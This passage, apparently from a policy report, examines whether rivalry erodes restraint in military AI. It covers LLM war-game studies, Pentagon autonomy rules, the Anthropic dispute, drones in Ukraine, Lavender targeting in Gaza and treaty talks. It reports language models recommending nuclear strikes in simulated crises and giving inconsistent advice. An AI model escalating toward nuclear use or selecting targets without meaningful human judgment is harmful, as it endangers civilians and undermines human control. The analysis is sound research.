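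The arms control scenarios bear most directly on restraint between rivals. Models had to choose between cooperating with an agreement and refusing. GLM refused in 72 percent of answers and Gemini in 69 percent, while ERNIE and GPT-5.2 cooperated more often than not. But when Jensen and colleagues repeated a small sample with "None of the above" as an option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. Real states also mostly accept limits only with conditions, such as inspections or equal cuts. Many of the refusals may therefore have occurred because the original questions offered no option to cooperate conditionally.

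The advice often changed when the same question was repeated. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. For 24 percent, the same model's advice was a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others, so an official who consulted it once would not know whether asking again would produce different advice.

The language used can also affect a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a test in which nine models took over the same crisis at its tenth round and made one decision, with only the language changed. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Two governments using the same model in different languages could therefore receive different advice about each other.

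These findings also go out of date quickly. Cobben and colleagues could not repeat their tests on Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro to check how stable the answers were, because the companies had already withdrawn both models. A ministry's own instructions, documents and software can change a model's behaviour further, so Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system in the exact form officials will use.

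## Military AI policy and use in war

A player in a war game loses nothing by being reckless, so the conduct of real armed forces is better evidence about restraint, even though they keep much of it secret. The four earlier questions help show whether a rival or something else reduced restraint in each case below. The American cases are easiest to judge because the United States publishes far more of its military rules than China or Russia does.

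### The American rule on autonomous weapons

Ashton Carter, then the US deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons in November 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not ban weapons that select and attack targets on their own. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate".

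Many people, including Pentagon officials, think this means that a person must approve every shot. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (War on the Rocks, 2025), Horowitz calls that a myth. He writes that people authorise force before they deploy a weapon, and that they don't continuously supervise even today's conventional weapons afterwards.

The strictest rules apply only to weapons that select their own targets. A missile is semi-autonomous if an officer selects a particular formation of enemy tanks and the missile then selects which of them to hit. A drone that searches an area and destroys any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model of tank is too general to count as a target selected by a person.

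Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before they enter service. At the first review, the officials check that the weapon will stop or request instructions if it cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. They also check for a plan to test it realistically, including against an enemy who tries to fool it. By the second review, tests must have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does not work as intended.

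Supervised systems that defend ships, bases and vehicles against incoming weapons need no such approval. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need". Software that recommends targets to officers is not a weapon, so it needs no senior review either, however much the officers rely on it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing this gap by treating the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

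The directive's stated aim is to minimise failures, but it defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". A government that wanted to move faster could therefore accept more risk without amending the directive.

Outsiders cannot tell how strictly officials apply the rule. If no weapon has gone through the senior review, as Breaking Defense (2023) observed, either no proposal has been autonomous and lethal enough to need it or the department has waived the requirement. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked, the Pentagon refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon.

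The written rule has nevertheless survived a long period of rivalry. In *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the Department of Defense cited changes in the security environment as one reason for the 2023 revision, but kept the core of the policy. Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a treaty, called the new version inadequate but agreed that it did not radically change the old one. But American restraint on this point has always been conditional. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that some senior defence leaders have said the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

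### The order to rewrite the rule

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which argues for adopting AI faster on the grounds that previous administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" and that competitors were using AI and autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties".

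The memorandum is one of the clearest cases of an American president citing rivals' lack of restraint as a reason to speed up. But it identifies no particular system or incident, and it requires rigorous testing and keeps commanders accountable. Ordering the revision of a safeguard does not in itself weaken it, though critics expected the revision to do so. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismissed the memorandum's promises about civil liberties as lip service.

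Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the deadline in a letter to Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war. Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed revision could lead to attacks on friendly troops and civilians. He added that a foreign adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident so that the host country would expel American forces. If he is right, a capable rival is a reason to test more. The race models leave this reason out because in them a rival can overtake a careless state but cannot exploit its mistakes.

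Congress has also tried to make the safeguards harder to remove. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would write the existing reviews into statute, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The draft would require a way for operators to intervene, a record of how each system selected its targets and a database of failures and near misses. It would also prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The text came mostly from Democrats, and the Republican majority accepted it while also urging the department to "maximize uses" of AI. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. Senators of both parties asked for more restraint than the administration wanted, despite the rivalry with China.

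A change in American targeting doctrine refers to rivals more directly. Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet, relayed a Western report on an internal Pentagon document that discusses moving to systems in which AI starts an action under human control. According to the document, the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress in AI might require fully autonomous systems, but under current rules people initiate the action. Life.ru (2026), another Russian outlet, attributes the report to Bloomberg. A spokesman for the Joint Chiefs of Staff attributed the revision to years of study. If the account is accurate, American planners expect rivalry to reduce human control but have not yet reduced it for that reason.

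### The January strategy and the new command

The Department of War's January 2026 memo, which put speed first, also gave officials less reason to be careful. Each month, the department's AI office ranks a wide range of projects by speed and impact. A system's future funding depends largely on how much people use it, and exercises that make no serious use of AI face a budget review. The memo's public text sets no comparable measure for errors or accidents. A manager will therefore fall in the rankings for delaying a system to run more tests, but may face no penalty for skipping them until something goes wrong.

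The memo launched seven projects. One, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents that help with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, Open Arsenal, is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Hegseth told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war and to update software faster than the enemy could adapt.

In a speech that month, published by the Department of War, he attributed the hurry partly to rivals, saying that the United States had to win "the strategic competition for 21st century technological supremacy". He also blamed mergers among arms manufacturers since the Cold War for keeping new firms out and leaving the department with a "risk averse culture".

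The administration's budget request is stronger evidence of falling restraint than the language the administration uses. Liang reports that the request would cut funding by two-thirds for the Pentagon's office of operational testing, which judges whether weapons work under realistic conditions. The Senate draft would give the same office more to do. Congress can refuse the cut, but the request shows that the department thought it could do without much of this safeguard.

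On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the armed forces' twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026). A four-star officer will lead it, and it will have some of the powers of a separate service, such as buying its own equipment. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) explains that the command is meant to fix a procurement system that cannot keep up with technology.

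In a speech reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), Hegseth used Ukraine as his main example. He said its lesson was that an army needs a system built to adapt, not that one type of drone wins wars. He named the team preparing the command Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen defeated a larger French army.

The team set its deadlines in a memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained:

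| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and tell the services to create careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress on the command's powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Send the president a nominee for commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Begin initial operations |

According to the memo, Hegseth is expected to delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass the necessary law. The description of the command's mission covers quick production, low cost and lasting combat power, but not testing or human judgment. Directive 3000.09 would still apply to the command's weapons, so this omission does not change the rules. Drone programmes are now scattered across the services, and a single headquarters could make testing more consistent. So far, the new command shows that the United States learns from other countries' wars, but it does not show that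 the country has become less careful.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The sharpest American conflict over military restraint has been between the government and Anthropic, one of its suppliers. For a long time, Anthropic was the only company whose frontier models ran on the military's classified networks. Its terms prohibited using them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The company did not reject autonomous weapons in principle but, according to Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, insisted that these limits remain until its models could be trusted not to fire on civilians or friendly soldiers.

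The January memo made a clash with Anthropic likely because it required officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract within 180 days. Anthropic refused to drop its two exceptions. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for products that an adversary might sabotage. Military contractors could no longer do business with Anthropic, and the department had six months to remove the company's models.

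OpenAI agreed to a replacement deal with the Pentagon the same day. The company's head of national security said the models would run only in the cloud, so that nobody could build them into weapons. The head of OpenAI's robotics team resigned in protest a few days later. Elon Musk's company xAI also supplied its Grok model for military use.

In June the president issued NSPM-11, directing agencies to make sure that no "commercial entity or adversary" can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. Chinese analysts at Fudan University, citing the Council on Foreign Relations, connect this clause to the dispute with Anthropic.

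In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation of Anthropic, made under another law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

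Restraint clearly fell in one respect, since the government punished a supplier for setting limits. The dispute was mostly about whether a company or the government decides how the armed forces use AI, and rivalry with China explains little of it. The memo behind the new contracts does mention an arms race, and a government that expects to fight China would not want a company to be able to veto its methods. But domestic surveillance has nothing to do with China's army, and the Pentagon gave up one of the best American models to make its point, which is odd for a state whose main aim is to stay ahead.

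Competition between companies mattered more than competition between states. Luke Barnes, a researcher at New York University quoted by Hiebert, argued that rewarding the first firm to cross an ethical line "starts a race to the bottom". Anthropic's refusal had little effect on what the Pentagon could do, because another supplier was ready within hours. Barnes expected the race to spread to rival countries, but that would require China to respond to American contract terms, and there is no sign yet that it has.

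### China's stated policy and what outsiders can see

In a position paper on military AI submitted to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in December 2021, China urged countries, especially major powers, to develop the technology prudently and not to seek absolute military advantage. It also said weapons should stay under human control, with people ultimately responsible for them. These are official statements about what all states should do, and they do not describe how the People's Liberation Army approves its weapons.

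China's position is less demanding because it narrowly defines the weapons it would ban. In a 2018 paper to the CCW, it described them as lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to switch off, indiscriminate and able to learn beyond human expectations. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five properties. China could support a ban on such weapons and still build every system that Directive 3000.09 classes as autonomous.

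The best evidence of what the PLA wants comes from Western researchers who read its purchasing notices. A Georgetown University team analysed thousands of requests issued since 2022 and found prototypes of AI that could pilot unmanned combat vehicles, respond to cyberattacks, track ships, and identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. Hiebert reports that the team sees distrust of the PLA's commanders as part of the motive. Xi Jinping has purged more than half of the army's top officers since 2022, and he may trust software more than his generals. Such distrust would be a domestic reason to reduce human control, separate from any American advance.

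Other evidence suggests caution. Sam Bresnick, also at Georgetown, reviewed Chinese military journals for a 2024 report, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. He found experts who doubted that the PLA was ready to use AI widely and worried about unreliable systems and poor data. Their articles do not bind the PLA, but they show that people around it understand the risks. Such experts also tend to think the United States is ahead, a belief that in the race models can lead to either recklessness or patience.

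Neither kind of source shows what happens to a system between its purchase and its use in battle. A procurement notice may be for a system that never works, and the most sensitive projects don't require public notices. Chinese state television has shown armed robot dogs in combat drills, but the footage can't establish whether software or an off-camera soldier chose the targets. China has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09, so there is no earlier rule for measuring a decline in restraint. The White House's claim that competitors neglect human oversight may be true of China, but the public evidence doesn't establish it.

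### Russia's stated policy and its drones

At a UN discussion in May 2023, a Russian diplomat acknowledged that many delegations cared most about human control but said that for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different". Russia's papers for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons accept human control as a limit but want each state to choose what form it takes. A government that holds this view has promised very little, so it can reduce human control without breaking its word.

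The main evidence about Russia's weapons comes from Ukraine. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency published an analysis of a captured Russian drone, the V2U. The agency said the drone could search for and select targets by itself and used a small computer made by the American company Nvidia. Ukraine has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as dangerous and Western export controls as too weak, but it had the wreckage to examine, whereas outsiders have no such physical evidence for most Chinese systems.

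Even if Ukraine is right that the V2U can select its own targets, the drone may not do so on every mission. It appeared during the war in Ukraine, when both sides were jamming each other's radios, so that war is a more likely cause of its development than any race with the United States.

### Ukraine: jamming and the loss of the radio link

The typical attack drone in Ukraine is a small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching video from its camera. Jamming often breaks the radio link in the last few hundred metres before the target. Engineers responded with software that locks onto a target the pilot has chosen and steers the drone the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar, who studied the technology for CSIS in 2025, reported that autonomous navigation could raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent.

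An army uses five to ten drones for each hit at the old rate and fewer than two at the new one. It also needs fewer skilled pilots than before, which helps a country that is short of soldiers. For a commander under attack, few arguments about human control could outweigh these advantages.

In this kind of attack, a person still selects the target, so the drone would count as semi-autonomous under the American directive. But once the link is lost, the pilot cannot call off the attack if a civilian appears.

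In October 2023 the Ukrainian company behind the Saker Scout drone told New Scientist that it could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment and attack without a human operator, and that Ukraine had used it this way on a small scale. A drone that attacks a type of vehicle, rather than a specific target chosen by an operator, is autonomous under Directive 3000.09. The company had a commercial interest in the claim, and no independent investigator observed the attacks, but the claim is consistent with Arbel and Tokson's account of drones on both sides that need no explicit permission to attack.

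Jamming has led Russia and Ukraine to use drones that need their pilots less, but also drones that keep the pilot in control. The second kind trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam, so the pilot keeps a clear picture and can change course until impact. Russia began using them widely in 2024, and Ukraine followed. The cable limits a drone's range and can snag, so armies have continued to work on autonomy.

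Ukraine is the clearest case in which restraint in the military use of AI loosened in response to an enemy. But the cause was jamming, which would have given an army the same reason to automate its drones even if the enemy had no AI.

### Gaza: more targets and less checking

The most detailed investigation of AI in targeting is about Israel. The journalist Yuval Abraham published it in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender, which scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

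Officers told him that before October 2023 the army had put only senior commanders on its list of people to kill at home, and had investigated each one at length. After the Hamas attack of 7 October, it extended the list to ordinary fighters, who were too numerous for people to investigate. About two weeks into the war, officers checked a sample of Lavender's results by hand and found them about 90 percent accurate. The army then let its staff use the lists without examining the underlying intelligence each time.

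A person still approved each target, but one officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each one, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. If the error rate in the sample held for all 37,000 people, around 3,700 of them were not militants. Officers also said that the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter it attacked.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for comparing sources of intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The New York Times examined Israeli military records and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, and reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. The army therefore began accepting more risk to civilians before it relied on Lavender's lists.

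Israel's restraint in Gaza collapsed quickly after Hamas attacked. But Hamas had no comparable AI and Israel was not afraid of falling behind it, so the case provides almost no evidence about competition over AI. The officers described a desire for revenge and constant pressure to produce more targets, and AI made it possible to keep up with that demand. Gaza is strong evidence that formal human approval can mean little in a fast war.

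### The 2026 war with Iran

American forces used Anthropic's model Claude in operations against Iran hours after the Pentagon had blacklisted the company. Citing The Wall Street Journal and Axios, Hiebert reports that Claude ran inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for military decisions. The military used it for intelligence assessments, strike planning and simulations of possible battles. The Pentagon evidently could not replace it immediately, which illustrates how quickly an armed force can come to depend on an AI system.

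These were all supporting tasks, and under American rules a person had to initiate each attack. But it matters how much work that person did. An officer who receives a target with its evidence attached may examine the evidence, or may approve the target in seconds, as the Israeli officers described. Reports that list Claude's tasks do not settle this question. Directive 3000.09 does not settle it either, because it covers weapon systems and not models that help to plan a strike.

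During the war, the United States also used drones that destroy themselves in the attack for the first time in combat. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) heard on 3 March that a unit called Task Force Scorpion had fired LUCAS drones a few days earlier, which American engineers had reverse-engineered from the Iranian Shahed. The United States copied a cheap airframe and a way of fighting from an enemy that had adopted them first, but people still choose the target when a drone flies to fixed coordinates.

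### Whether restraint was itself costly

Charles Ferguson, a technology investor and film director, believes that the United States lost the war with Iran because it was too slow to adopt AI. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026), he argues that tens of thousands of coordinated drones a day could have found Iran's missile launchers, protected Gulf oil facilities and perhaps kept the Strait of Hormuz open.

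He gives four reasons why armies will hand more decisions to machines. Nobody can direct hundreds of thousands of weapons a day by hand. AI already finds targets and evades defences better than people do. Only machines can react in time to an attack by 10,000 drones. Cheap chips let each drone make decisions without an operator when the enemy jams its radio. In his view, a state that insists on human control of every weapon will lose to one that does not.

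He cites Ukraine as proof that such a force is possible. He says Ukraine produces 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day, while an American plan of December 2025 aimed for 300,000 by 2027, roughly a twentieth of Ukraine's output. He attributes 70 to 80 percent of Russian casualties to drones. Many of his figures come from Ukrainian officials, and one claim comes from a private conversation with an investor in Ukraine's arms industry. He discloses investments in Nvidia and many AI start-ups, which would profit from the spending he recommends.

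He makes a strong case about production but not about restraint. The failures he describes are expensive aircraft carriers, slow contractors, poor cooperation with Ukraine and a lack of drone factories. None of these was a decision to hold back for safety. He gives no example of a safety test or the rule on human judgment blocking a weapon that would have helped in Iran. The United States could have bought a million more drones without changing Directive 3000.09.

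His third reason is harder to answer. If defence against a swarm has to happen faster than a person can react, a person cannot approve each shot. But the directive already exempts supervised systems that defend ships and bases against such attacks. The argument does not apply to offensive strikes on buildings or people, where an army can usually wait for human approval.

One reason to go slower is military. A weapon that hits the wrong target wastes ammunition, kills friendly troops or turns an ally against the war. Gallego points out that American power depends on access to other countries' bases, and that a single incident could end that access. Another reason is to protect civilians. Lavender let Israel attack far more people than its analysts could have investigated, and Israel's own sample found that one in ten of the people Lavender marked was the wrong person. Moving faster would have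 produced more of these errors.

The arguments for speed and for restraint in military AI can both be correct, but about different systems. In Ukraine, terminal guidance made drones much more effective at hitting targets that a person had already chosen, whereas in Gaza, mass scoring of potential targets replaced that human choice. A government that treats all delay as weakness, or all automation as reckless, will misjudge one of these systems.

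### Which cases support the claim

The table applies the four questions to each case. Ukraine supports only a broad form of the claim, that wartime pressure from an enemy reduces human control. The January strategy is closer to what most writers mean by erosion, because a state at peace with its main competitor lowered its standards, citing a race.

| Case | Did restraint fall? | Role of a rival | Other causes | Verdict |
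|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 strategy | Yes, on paper | Officials cited a race but no foreign act | Slow procurement, pace of commercial AI | Partly supports |
| Drones in Ukraine | Yes, in some attacks | Enemy jamming | Shortage of soldiers | Supports in a broad form |
| Directive 3000.09, 2012–2023 | No | Leaders said rivals might force a change | None needed | Does not support |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Not so far | Lessons from Ukraine | Slow procurement | Does not support |
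| Dispute with Anthropic | Yes, in limits set by suppliers | Slight | Control over suppliers, competition between firms | Does not support |
| Targeting in Gaza | Yes, severely | An attack, but no race over AI | Demand for targets, revenge | Does not support |
| Order to rewrite the directive | Depends on the new text | Officials cited competitors' conduct | Dislike of earlier rules | Cannot be judged |
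| China's military AI | Unknown | Unclear | Distrust of commanders | Cannot be judged |
| Russia's military AI | Unknown, since it promised little | War with Ukraine | Jamming | Cannot be judged |
| Targeting in Iran | Unknown | Iran's drones prompted a copy | Dependence on existing software | Cannot be judged |

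## Treaty talks and US–China agreements on military AI

In the third week of November 2026, American diplomats in Geneva resisted a treaty on autonomous weapons, while the US president agreed with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that people should stay involved in major military decisions. These positions are hard to reconcile, but the treaty would have restricted the United States much more. It might have kept American forces from using weapons they want, whereas the understanding with Xi left its main terms undefined and gave neither side a way to check on the other.

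### Thirteen years of talks in Geneva

States adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 1980 as a framework to which they could add protocols, each with rules for one kind of weapon. It now has five protocols, the newest from 2003. Magnus Løvold (2026) explains in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that a protocol on autonomous weapons would be the sixth. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants such a protocol. The convention has 128 member states, and in practice any one of them can block a decision by objecting.

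The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, and experts met informally from 2014 to 2016. The Fifth Review Conference then set up a formal group of government experts. In 2019 the members endorsed 11 guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. Two years later the Sixth Review Conference ended without an agreement to negotiate a treaty.

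In 2023 the members asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, according to United Nations (2025). Diplomats use "instrument" for almost any agreed text, from a treaty to a list of voluntary guidelines, so governments that disagreed about a treaty could work on the same draft. By March 2026 the draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control" over autonomous weapons, ThePrint reported.

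The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks in a United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting. American and Russian delegates had first deleted or weakened passages that most others supported. Turkey did not block the report, but according to another United Nations transcript, it rejected any use of the text as a step towards binding rules and denied that the references to human control created new legal duties. The consensus was therefore weaker than it seemed, because governments still disagreed about the purpose of the text they had agreed on.

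### How large the majority for a treaty is

Support for negotiations grew quickly in the group's last year. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), which campaigns for a ban. By August 2026, the campaign counted more than 70 (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

The UN General Assembly cannot order the CCW to do anything, but its votes show where governments stand. In December 2023, 152 countries, including the United States, voted for its first resolution on autonomous weapons. Russia voted against it and China abstained. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in the Assembly's disarmament committee for the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). This time the United States voted against, along with Russia,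 Belarus, North Korea and Israel. Nine countries abstained.

The American reversal followed a change of government, but the proposal before states had also changed. The 2023 resolution mainly asked the UN secretary-general for a report, which commits no state to anything.

The 163 votes also overstate support for a treaty, because a country could vote for "an instrument" and still want a voluntary one. During the November conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots published a count headlined *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The legal news site Jurist describes the same 98 more loosely, as states that support a binding text or are open to negotiating one. Løvold cites another tally of 130. On any of these counts, a majority of the world's governments, or close to it, would at least discuss binding rules. But most of them have no prospect of fielding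 large autonomous forces, so they would give up little by accepting such rules.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

States had two proposals to consider when the Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year. Their paper left specific prohibitions to the negotiators. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the responsible committee, had suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028.

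Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. The United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and that the other delegations went on meeting informally to get around its veto. These meetings kept the discussion going, but any result still needed Russia's consent.

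A clear majority backed a protocol by 2028 early in the week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording as it shrank:

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
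| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would "specify" and "codify" existing law |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The majority lost more when "protocol" was cut on Friday night than when "negotiate" became "elaborate", the change that has received most of the attention. A protocol would have been binding. The removal of "prohibitions and restrictions" on Saturday then left the negotiators free to produce a text that forbids nothing. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" until the end, but a mandate to "elaborate" can still lead to a binding treaty. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored the UN resolution that created a committee to "elaborate" a convention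 on cybercrime, and that committee produced a binding treaty five years later.

Jurist reports that Russia argued that existing international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already covers autonomous weapons. Russia also cited its own earlier paper on balancing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Its head of delegation reportedly told others that he had no instructions from Moscow that would let him accept negotiations of any kind. The United States preferred voluntary norms.

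Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument". Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their demands in the last hours of the talks because they feared leaving with nothing.

Under the final decision, the expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide its legal form when the draft is finished. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it. Both reactions are reasonable. The decision goes further than the old mandate, which asked only for elements of an instrument, but it is a retreat from what most delegations wanted on Monday, and it leaves Russia and the United States able to veto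 a protocol in 2028 as well.

Løvold concludes that governments wanting rules must now pursue them outside the CCW. Canada and Norway took this route with landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. They produced treaties with real prohibitions by leaving out states that would not accept them, and the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could make these weapons less respectable and might discourage some companies from producing them, but it would not directly limit competition among the three states that matter most.

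### China's ambiguous position

China's position has been easier to misread than Russia's or the United States', because China supports arms control in general terms. In a government paper published by China Daily, it favours strengthening international legal mechanisms on conventional weapons while "balancing the legitimate security needs of all countries and humanitarian concerns". Russia cites a similar balance to argue against a treaty. In June 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in Geneva that weapons should stay under human control.

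China was not one of the five countries that voted against negotiations in October, and the EU diplomats who spoke to Politico did not name it among those resisting binding rules. This is weak evidence that China is willing to be bound, because it did not have to reveal whether it would accept a protocol while Russia and the United States were blocking one. Even its support for a ban would reveal little, because it defined the banned weapons so narrowly in 2018.

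Other Chinese officials stress the military value of AI. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle", and pointed to AI-directed strikes in the war with Iran.

### Voluntary declarations on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started the conferences on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. Each conference ended with a declaration that had no legal force. Governments that dislike binding rules often recommend voluntary ones of this kind.

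| Conference | Governments that endorsed the declaration | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 present | No | No |

Russia endorsed none of these declarations, and the organisers had not invited it to The Hague. The declaration at A Coruña, in Spain, affirmed that people are responsible for weapons that use AI, and encouraged testing, risk assessment and clear chains of command. An army that already followed these practices would have had to change almost nothing. Britain, France, Germany and South Korea signed it, and so did Ukraine, which was at war.

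Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said governments at the conference faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while adversaries moved ahead. However, the declaration was voluntary, so a signatory could have abandoned it as soon as a rival gained an advantage. Poor relations between Washington and its European allies are probably part of why the United States refused to sign.

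In 2023 the United States launched its own voluntary rules at The Hague, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The declaration recommends review by senior officials, testing and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states have endorsed it, but neither China nor Russia has. The main rivals thus no longer sign the same rules in large groups, even when the rules are voluntary, and their remaining agreements are bilateral.

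### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, a year after the summit at which Kissinger and Allison had wanted them to discuss AI. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this statement in their accounts of the meeting, so neither can easily deny having agreed to it.

The joint statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before a president decides, officers and machines must detect a possible attack, judge whether it is real and prepare options. If an AI system wrongly reported 200 incoming missiles and recommended an immediate reply, a president with ten minutes and no other source of information might approve the launch, and the government would still have kept its promise. The United States had set itself a stricter standard in its 2022 nuclear policy,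 which kept people involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such a decision.

Neither state can check whether the other complies. The Sweden-based researcher Lora Saalman, cited in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), considers the statement an important point of agreement, but sees signs that both countries are building AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. They can do so without breaching the statement because it permits almost everything short of an automatic launch.

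### Two accounts of the September 2026 summit

Before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. American officials proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Under Biden, the two governments had held only one round of talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024.

*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes the separate accounts that the US and Chinese governments published after Trump and Xi met. The American account is more specific about procedure, announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with another exchange of views by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". In the Chinese account, the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse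 of AI", and "AI must be kept under human control".

These differences would matter in a dispute. "Can continue" creates no duty to continue. China wrote about AI in general, while the Trump administration prefers to call the technology "super intelligence." Read literally, the American term covers only systems far beyond human ability, so it would exclude a faulty targeting program on a destroyer. An "incident" could mean a crashed drone, a stolen model or a cyberattack by software that escaped its operators. Without an agreed threshold, a government that keeps quiet about an embarrassing failure can argue that the failure did not qualify as an incident.

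### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Bessent described the result to the television channel CNBC the next day, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) records. In one interview he gave three versions of it:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
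- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

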